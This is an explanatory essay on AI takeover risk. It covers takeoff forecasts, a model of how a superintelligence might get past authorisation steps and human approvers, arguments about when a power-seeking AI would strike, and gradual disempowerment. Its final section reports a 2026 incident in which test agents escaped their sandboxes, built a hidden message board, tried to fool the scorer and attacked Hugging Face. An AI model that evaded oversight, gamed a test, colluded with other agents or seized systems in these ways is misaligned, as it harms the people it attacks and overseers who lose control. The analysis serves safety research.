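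Erdil doubted that the loop would last long enough to cause an explosion. AI would have to keep finding large improvements, over many factors of ten, with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. He thought the evidence too weak to give this a high probability. His median date for full automation was 2040, so he saw a small chance of very rapid change soon and otherwise expected a long wait. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate a great deal after that, and weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly.

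Other forecasts from the same month were closer to Kokotajlo's. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI can judge its own research. AI learns fastest where it can check its results automatically, as in mathematics. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better training data explained more of the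 progress since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and from generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This makes the work easier to automate, but it doesn't show that an AI could set all its own research goals.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and imagines AI researchers making the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, in one year. Erdil described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months. Even these large speed-ups would take months rather than weeks. Most of these forecasts are about when superintelligence might arrive, so even a high probability for 2027 or 2028 is little evidence about whether the final rise would take weeks.

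Evidence from late 2026 makes a rise over months more plausible than it was a year earlier. METR measured a large acceleration, found that AI probably caused most of it, and saw nothing obvious to stop it from growing. A rise within weeks would require AI that does the research alone, a starting pace perhaps ten times faster than one doubling every four months, and large gains that don't have to wait for long training runs. METR's published figures don't show any of these conditions, but they don't rule out that they will appear once AI takes over the remaining work.

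If they did appear, the measurements might come too late. Benchmark trends emerge only after a company has built and tested several models. Zinner found that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. Some researchers have proposed limiting how much capability may rise in a month, which would require a faster measure than benchmark trends.

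## Does greater intelligence quickly become control over the world?

A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow would own no factories, command no soldiers and hold no passwords except those its developers had given it. In a paper from November 2026, Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, assumes such a system exists and asks how quickly it could gain catastrophic power. Luuk concludes that it would usually have to wait, either for experimental results or for somebody's permission. The main exception is a catastrophe that an AI could cause through computers alone, and markets, power grids and armed forces all run partly on computers.

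### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control, which people often conflate when they call an AI "smarter". Intelligence is skill at choosing which ideas to test. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing power, the more intelligent one proposes more ideas that turn out to be right. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running an experiment or breaking in anywhere. Control, as before, is the set of actions open to the system. An AI that breaks into a database therefore gains control first, and knowledge as a result.

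Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, and writes a system's ability to affect the world as IKC + KC + C. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures that don't require great intelligence to follow, and the third covers access alone. For example, an unremarkable leader who inherits a police state can do enormous harm through the third term alone.

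Under Luuk's formula, a system with perfect intelligence but scores of only 0.1 for knowledge and control has a total of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.12. Halving its intelligence lowers the total only to 0.115, while doubling its control raises it to 0.24. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It isn't evidence that control matters most, because Luuk built in that result by putting control in every term.

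The argument for the formula is partly historical. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments that prompted the theory. This is good evidence that intelligence can't replace missing knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how much knowledge a modern AI would lack, since it would start with most of what people have written down.

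### Six conditions and three routes

Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions, counting minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow:

- T1: A superintelligent AI exists.
- T2: It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- T3: If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns its knowledge into control over something catastrophic, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
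- T5: With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It uses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if the AI has or soon gets the knowledge it needs, gains control quickly and then acts at once. Luuk assumes that the AI would act at once and concentrates on T3 and T4.

An AI could meet all six conditions without taking over, for example if it set off one terrible weapon and lost its computers the following week.

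An AI could meet the conditions by three routes. In the first, a system capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past a narrow authorisation step, where a person or a separate system must approve an action before it goes ahead. In the second, everything decisive happens in software, so the AI can test its ideas and gain access at computer speed. In the third, the AI has to invent a new physical technology and make it work.

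Luuk's case is strongest against the third route. Bostrom's fastest scenario depends on that route, since its weapons come from machinery nobody has built. An AI that took over existing markets, grids and armed forces would mostly follow the first two routes, so Luuk's best argument does not apply directly to the claim that an AI could take them over within weeks.

### Waiting for experiments

On the third route, the AI runs into what Luuk calls the experimental bottleneck. However good an idea is, somebody has to test it, and many tests take a long time. Chemists estimate that around 10³³ molecules might make useful drugs. Making one of them takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. An AI could run many experiments side by side, but each would take as long as before, and researchers often can't design the next experiment until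 they have the result of the last.

Others dispute how many experiments a very intelligent system would need. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on public roads. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, the cars took so long to develop because they learned little from each hour of driving, and future AIs could learn more from each hour than people do.

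Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that even correct reasoning needs confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. But the prediction was right all along, and an AI willing to gamble could act on a theory without waiting for confirmation. The gamble would be riskier for a machine with many new parts, any of which might fail, and a failed attempt could reveal the AI's plans.

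### The advantage of a better searcher

Luuk also puts a limit on how much intelligence can speed up a search. Imagine two searchers choosing from the same pool of options, of which a share q is productive. A searcher with skill b goes straight to the best option with probability b. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability q. Its chance of success on each try is therefore b + (1 − b)q, and the advantage M of a searcher with skill b₁ over one with skill b₂ is the ratio of their chances:

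M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)q) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)q)

Suppose one option in ten is productive, and the two searchers have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. The better searcher succeeds on 91% of its tries and the other on 19%, so M is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If half the options were productive, M would be only 1.7, because the weaker searcher would often find a productive option by chance. If one in a hundred were productive, M would be 8.3. As productive options become rarer, chance successes become negligible and M approaches b₁ / b₂, which is 9.

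How much time the same advantage saves depends on how long each test takes. If one option in ten is productive and each test takes a day, the better searcher needs about 26 hours for each success and the weaker one about five days. If each test takes six months, the better searcher needs about six and a half months and the weaker one more than two and a half years.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the skill values in the example. Since b can't be higher than 1, the best possible searcher has an advantage of at most 10 over a searcher with a skill of 0.1, but of up to 1,000 over one with a skill of 0.001. Nobody has measured b for an AI planning a takeover or for the people who would try to stop it, so the formula implies a ceiling of unknown height.

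### Six simulated settings

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation. A searcher works through 100 possible discoveries, some of which depend on others. Most settings also include many duds. The searcher starts knowing 70% of the discoveries in two settings and 10% in the other four. A test takes one unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. In two settings, ten of the discoveries that most others depend on require authorisation, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each of the six settings 100 times at each of five skill levels, for a total of 3,000 runs. The table shows the average time an ordinary searcher (b = 0.1) and a superintelligent one (b = 0.9) took to make every discovery open to them.

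| Setting | Ordinary searcher | Superintelligent searcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, three duds for each real option | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, no authorisation steps | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisation steps | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
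| Physical, with authorisation steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The first two settings differ only in the number of duds. Adding duds raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary searcher becomes much slower, while the superintelligent one is no faster than before. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Superintelligence adds little to easy tasks, and tasks hard enough for it to matter often involve slow tests. The dilemma has less force against a takeover, which requires the AI to finish quickly but not to be many times faster than a person. In the digital setting without authorisation steps, the superintelligent searcher finishes quickly and is also many times faster than a person.

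Authorisation steps cut the superintelligent searcher's digital speed-up over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that the steps slow a superintelligence disproportionately, because it wastes so little time on duds that waiting for approval takes up most of its schedule. This is right proportionally, since the superintelligent searcher takes 4.9 times as long as before and the ordinary one only 1.6 times. But the steps add less time for the superintelligent searcher (41 units) than for the ordinary one (56 units). Even with the steps, the superintelligent searcher finishes well before an ordinary searcher without them.

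The steps therefore give defenders more time, but how much more depends on how long a unit represents. They stretch the superintelligent searcher's work from about ten hours to two days if a digital test takes an hour, or from ten days to more than seven weeks if it takes a day. The simulation can't show which of these is closer to a real attempt to take over a market or a grid.

### Approval steps that nobody can fool

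Luuk describes the simulated authorisation steps as delays "that no amount of intelligence can bypass". The searcher can't lie to the approver, forge the approval or look for another way in. The approver can't refuse a request either, so every test goes ahead after the delay. Real authorisation steps could be much weaker, because an AI might get round them, or much stronger, because people can refuse.

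Luuk argues that outside the simulation, an AI that fools one operator should still fail if a second person has to approve the action through a separate channel, or if someone has to turn a physical key. Some people object that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if they are right, restricting an AI's control is ultimately futile, and only the AI's own goals could protect people. But superintelligence alone doesn't prove them right. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to use it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do this depends on how engineers built the particular system.

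The search model is also very abstract, as Luuk acknowledges. It fixes the length of a test, although an AI might invent instruments that make later tests faster. It leaves out races between rivals and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. All the searchers choose from the same list and end up with roughly the same discoveries, so a superintelligence only makes them sooner. But people who fear superintelligence mostly fear that it would think of things nobody had put on the list.

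Luuk concedes that purely digital domains are an exception to much of the argument. An AI can test an idea there almost instantly, and if it gets past the safeguards and acts at once, people have no time to respond. Luuk's examples include financial transfers at machine speed. Digital approvals also rely on cryptography, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and large technology companies are urging a rapid move to new methods after recent advances. Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop" by making the most dangerous digital actions wait for an event outside the computer.

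### Speed, numbers and persuasion

Luuk's simulation includes the time taken to run tests but not the time taken to choose them. This matters little in the physical settings. In digital work, however, a person may spend most of the day thinking and only seconds waiting for a result, so the simulation makes the ordinary searcher look much faster than a real one. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person would do about seven weeks of human thinking in a day.

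The simulation also has only one searcher at a time, whereas Karnofsky's argument rests on hundreds of millions of copies. Luuk replies that running many experiments in parallel takes equipment, money and permission, which an AI would first have to obtain. That is a good answer for laboratory work. To run tests in software, the copies would need only computers, though a great many of them.

The speed and number of an AI's actions could also weaken the authorisation steps. A response to Narayanan and Kapoor published by the technology publisher O'Reilly singles out the risk from AI acting in greater volumes and at greater speeds than ever before. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can usefully review every decision an AI makes. They expect that reviewers would end up approving decisions automatically, or that companies would lose business to competitors with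 fewer checks. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which scale better. A few authorisation steps at the most dangerous points, as Luuk recommends, would be easier to staff than a review of everything, but they would be enough only if the AI couldn't do serious harm through the thousands of smaller actions that nobody reviewed.

An AI could persuade a human approver to let it act, without exploiting any technical flaw. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They noted that in some widely cited experiments, the people being persuaded had nothing to lose, or at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Such results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into something dangerous.

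AI Futures Project sees no reason for persuasive ability to stop at the human level. The most persuasive person in a village is usually less persuasive than the most persuasive person in a city, and someone who had met only villagers would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This argument shows that we shouldn't assume today's most persuasive people mark the limit, but it doesn't show how far beyond them an AI could go. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) examines the narrower question of when models out-persuade people who have an incentive to persuade. Doing so in a study is still some way from gaining control of a power station.

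An AI might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an AI-driven takeover would be easier if the AIs were helping willing people who already had considerable power. According to the paper, attempts by power-hungry people are therefore likely to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone. This weakens Luuk's argument, which relies on several separate approvals. Requiring two officials to agree can protect a system against an AI that has fooled one of them, but not if both want what the AI is offering.

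### The normal-technology objection

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence should start from power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though their biology is little different. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they expect people and institutions to decide how much power it gets.

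They also expect that an AI would have to do well at less important decisions before an organisation let it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Even useful technology spreads slowly. Electric generators became common but did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly argues that even after a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs, companies would have to reorganise their work and workers would have to learn when to trust the systems.

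These delays are good reasons to expect AI to transform the whole economy slowly, but a takeover might require only a few institutions to move fast. AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that people adopt AI quickly when nobody has to approve it. But they are weak evidence that institutions will quickly let AI act by itself, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their objection applies at most to financial markets and power grids.

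Requiring an AI to earn access is also less of a safeguard if the AI can pretend. Testing would catch a robot that steals paperclips, but a deceptive AI would pass every test until it had the power it wanted. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains most of its power by being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can study during testing and detect with the help of other AIs. AI Futures Project agrees that such methods could work while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which keeps out most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency.

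In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They thought this unlikely because an AI would need long experience of the real world to become so capable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still considered the framework correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI of the present kind will soon take over a power grid, but it is much weaker against arguments that, like Luuk's, start by assuming a superintelligence.

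## Why might an AI seize control suddenly instead of waiting?

An AI able to take over a power grid would still need a reason to do it, and a reason to do it now instead of next year. The standard argument is that an AI would want power because power helps with almost any goal. This explains little about when it would act, and most of the AIs in the published scenarios wait. A newer argument is that an AI might strike early, despite poor odds, if it expected to lose its chance. Others think no AI would need to seize control, because people will hand it over for profit.

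### Power as a means to other ends

An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would bear nobody any ill will, but it would still have a reason to acquire computers and to stay switched on. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification, and acquire resources.

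Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word suggested a psychological urge. An agent can pursue an aim without such an urge, as most people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

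Instrumental convergence also explains how an AI's behaviour could change abruptly while its goal stayed the same. The pi calculator might cooperate with people for years because they keep supplying it with computers. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

### Doubts about the thesis

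Power can be useful but not worth the effort or risk of getting it. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to recheck that it has made 32. This makes sense only if acquiring the extra resources has no downside. If the AI might lose its paperclips in the attempt, it would do better to stop. Bostrom also acknowledges that the reasons for expansion are much less clear when an agent may have rivals of similar power.

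Carl Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on what it expects from cooperation, from successful aggression and from failure. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100, failure at 0 and a peaceful arrangement with people at 10. A takeover attempt is worthwhile for it only if the chance of success is above 10%. If the arrangement were worth 50, the chance would have to be above 50%. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose goals take few resources to satisfy, and making credible promises to satisfy them, though this would do little to restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

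Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that future AIs will make such calculations. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises the theoretical argument for assuming that an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and judges its actions purely by their consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex, with many humanlike motives and personas absorbed from human writing. He still takes the danger seriously, and says a model might, for example, learn to seek power from the science fiction in its training data.

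Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wants both paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. If it gets enough staples, it will spend its remaining resources on paperclips, and the same is true of an AI with a hundred goals. Other critics of the essay added that power also appeals to agents guided by virtues or rules, and that the complexity of today's models reflects limitations they will outgrow.

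Yudkowsky's reply addresses the word "single" but assumes that the AI judges actions by their consequences, which Amodei also disputes. A person with many motives may turn down power because getting it would mean lying to friends. It is unclear whether a much more capable AI would still have a similar reluctance, and experts are divided about the broader risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

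Amodei's view doesn't rule out a sudden attempt to seize control. An AI with a jumble of humanlike motives would be unlikely to scheme patiently for years, but it might act rashly.

### Now or later

The argument about timing assumes an AI that wants power and is becoming more capable. Waiting would improve its chance of success, but it might never get to try. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or that its developers might replace it with a newer model. People might also discover its intentions, or a rival AI might take over first.

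The AI therefore has to compare its chance of success if it tries now with its chance if it tries later, after multiplying the later chance by the probability that it will still be around to try, with the same goals. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Success if it tries now | Success if it tries in a year | Probability that it can still try | Overall chance if it waits | Better choice |
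|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 50% | 20% | Wait |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | Try now |
| 30% | 40% | 90% | 36% | Wait |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 20% | Try now |

The AI in the second row would fail 99 times out of 100, but waiting would be even worse for it. An AI is most likely to be in that position early on, when it is still weak and its developers expect to replace it soon. *Can the AI afford to wait?* concludes that the first attempt may be weaker and easier to defeat than people tend to assume. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* reaches a similar conclusion and presents it as some cause for optimism, because a failed attempt would be a warning. Some attempts might be very easy to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a lab that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

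The AI in the last row also acts early because it may lose its chance, but it would succeed almost one time in three, which makes this case more worrying.

A patient AI would stop waiting when the risk of losing its opportunity outweighed the likely gain in its chance of success. Suppose that risk is 10% each month. Waiting another month makes sense only if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than a ninth, say from 9% to more than 10%. A system that is improving quickly could manage that for a long time. But once its chance reaches 90%, it gains nothing by waiting, because even if success would be certain in a month, its overall chance would still be only 90%. With a monthly risk of 1%, it could wait until its chance reached 99%. Frequent retraining and replacement would thus tend to make attempts earlier and less likely to succeed, while an AI that saw little risk of being replaced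 could wait until it was almost sure to win.

### Reasons to doubt an early attempt

How much an AI would lose by waiting depends partly on whether training would change its goals. If an AI already does whatever earns a high score, its underlying goal no longer affects the score. Training then puts no particular pressure on the goal to change or stay the same, so it might drift by accident. *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes this drift as likely but offers no measurements.

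An AI might also not mind being replaced if it expected later models to share some of its goals, since it could leave the takeover to them. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* calls this a cause for pessimism because such an AI would keep quiet, giving people no warning.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical early AI that wants power but never attempts a takeover, because it knows it has no realistic chance and no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers learn nothing about its aims, and nine months later they deploy a more capable model, which eventually takes over.

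Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks people could do better by offering the early AI a deal. The AI would reveal its real aims and help make its successors safe, and in return, a foundation would hold money to spend on the AI's behalf. An AI with less than a 1% chance of lasting influence might accept modest terms. But it would have to believe that people would pay, and it couldn't take them to court if they didn't. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post lists other peaceful options for AIs, such as trading, seeking legal rights or arguing openly for their values, and thinks that AIs near human level would probably prefer these to a risky attempt to take over the world.

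The comparison of chances also assumes the AI knows its odds. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that an AI would struggle to tell when the right moment had come, especially if people were heavily testing and monitoring it. It might also need to coordinate with other AIs. These difficulties would make a careful AI wait longer, but an overconfident one might act too soon. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought early systems would vary, with some breaking out and others waiting, whether or not it made sense. Another expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success to be fairly rational.

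If people are likely to shut an AI down at the first sign of trouble, it has more reason to act before they notice anything, and if they expect it to do that, they have more reason to shut it down early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weak AI might cause a visible disaster, but doubt that people would draw the right conclusion. The AI's makers could blame the disaster on its stupidity and promise a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because it would not make a clumsy attempt to seize control. This is compatible with the timing argument, which predicts weak attempts only from weak systems. The disagreement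 is instead about whether a failed attempt would make people much more careful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that risky research on viruses continued after the COVID pandemic, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak as its cause.

### Control given away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that requires no AI to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

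AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people. Companies would let AI choose investments and suppliers because it would decide faster and better than people, and competition would push other companies to drop human approval too. As people earned a smaller share of the economy's income, their spending would have less influence over what it produced. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their profits to shape laws and public opinion in their favour. The economy might boom throughout, but people would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

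Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could gradually lose control even if each AI system faithfully followed its owner's wishes, because competition among the owners would drive the process. If they are right, safety requires more than catching treacherous AIs. But this process would take longer than weeks, because it depends on investment, hiring and elections.

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) also begins with a gradual loss of human control. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, so AI will improve faster at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. Investors may own shares in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they influence those companies. For a while people can correct such failures by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand,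 and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second half of the essay, which is more violent, training may produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. These would be hard to spot, because being useful is also a good way to gain influence. The systems behave well while people could still recover from their misbehaviour, but they have less reason to cooperate once society depends on automation so heavily that it could not survive many systems failing at once. A war or natural disaster then sets off a chain of failures, and people lose control for good. People might also lose control without a visible catastrophe, through a lockout in which military leaders give an order and the machines ignore it. One reader complained that the essay made it too easy to imagine a takeover without robot armies, when every army that mattered would be robotic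 by that stage.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual accounts leave out resistance. Jedlička notes that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who lost their jobs or political influence would probably organise, and some countries might take a different course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider this, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the opposition, but they don't show that the companies would win everywhere.

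### Signs that would favour a sudden takeover

A sudden takeover would be more likely if AI capability rose much faster than people put AI to use. Christiano accepts that if takeoff were fast enough, society would have little time to hand anything over to AI, and he would expect something closer to the traditional picture of one AI surprising its makers. Evidence that an AI pursued the same unauthorised aim across many unrelated tasks would also make a sudden takeover seem more likely, because a surprise seizure, unlike gradual disempowerment, requires a lasting goal.

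Signs of a gradual takeover would include a long fall in workers' share of income, and companies or ministries that tried to take decisions back from AI and found they could no longer manage without it.

Failed attempts by weak systems would show that some AIs seek power and don't always wait. The absence of such attempts would be much less informative, because we would expect it both if AIs had no wish for power and if they were waiting for better odds.

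A gradual transfer of authority to AI could also end in a sudden takeover. As long as people keep giving AI more authority, an AI that wants power can improve its chances of gaining control by doing its job. If the public turned against AI and governments began to take that authority back, its chances would start to fall. It would then have the most reason to act, according to the timing argument.

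## What have AI agents already done outside their limits?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents launching an attack without authorisation. It is therefore some of the best evidence about whether people could lose control of AI systems, even though the agents were only trying to pass a test.

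### Missed warnings

The agents first broke their limits when they got stuck on tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet.

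OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't understand what the board was for. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused the service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

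The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent has to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure the full extent of their abilities. It also had automatic monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on these tests. The company later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

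Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July an agent set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used it over the next five days. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

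Most of this effort went into fooling the program that scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fake evidence that they had. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

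The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Some persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that would probably ruin the persuaded agents' own chances but might help the group. The coordination was far from perfect, and agents sometimes got in each other's way or ignored requests to stop.

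On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed online. The next day, agents began breaking into the company's systems to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours and found that over 90% quickly joined the attack.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task or was wrong. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. It had waited for approval but didn't check whether the other agent had any right to give it. A real authorisation step would have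 to prevent that kind of mistake.

### How it ended

The attack weakened early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once. METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert about unusual account activity led staff to them, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first, and OpenAI didn't discover its part in the attack until 20 July. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled the storage areas that held the message board. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that ran on the family of models mainly responsible, but it later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training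 for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI also paused some of its AI training for two weeks.

The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

The outage on 4 July was a disruption, and the agents also captured parts of Hugging Face's systems, which they controlled for about two days. The incident was not a takeover, because people got everything back. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test. But human command also requires people to see what a system is doing, and for 11 days after the new message board appeared, OpenAI didn't know it had a reason to stop the test.

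The agents didn't try to keep their access against a determined effort to shut them down, so the quick recovery is weak evidence about how people would fare against an AI that tried to avoid being shut down.

### Anthropic's incidents

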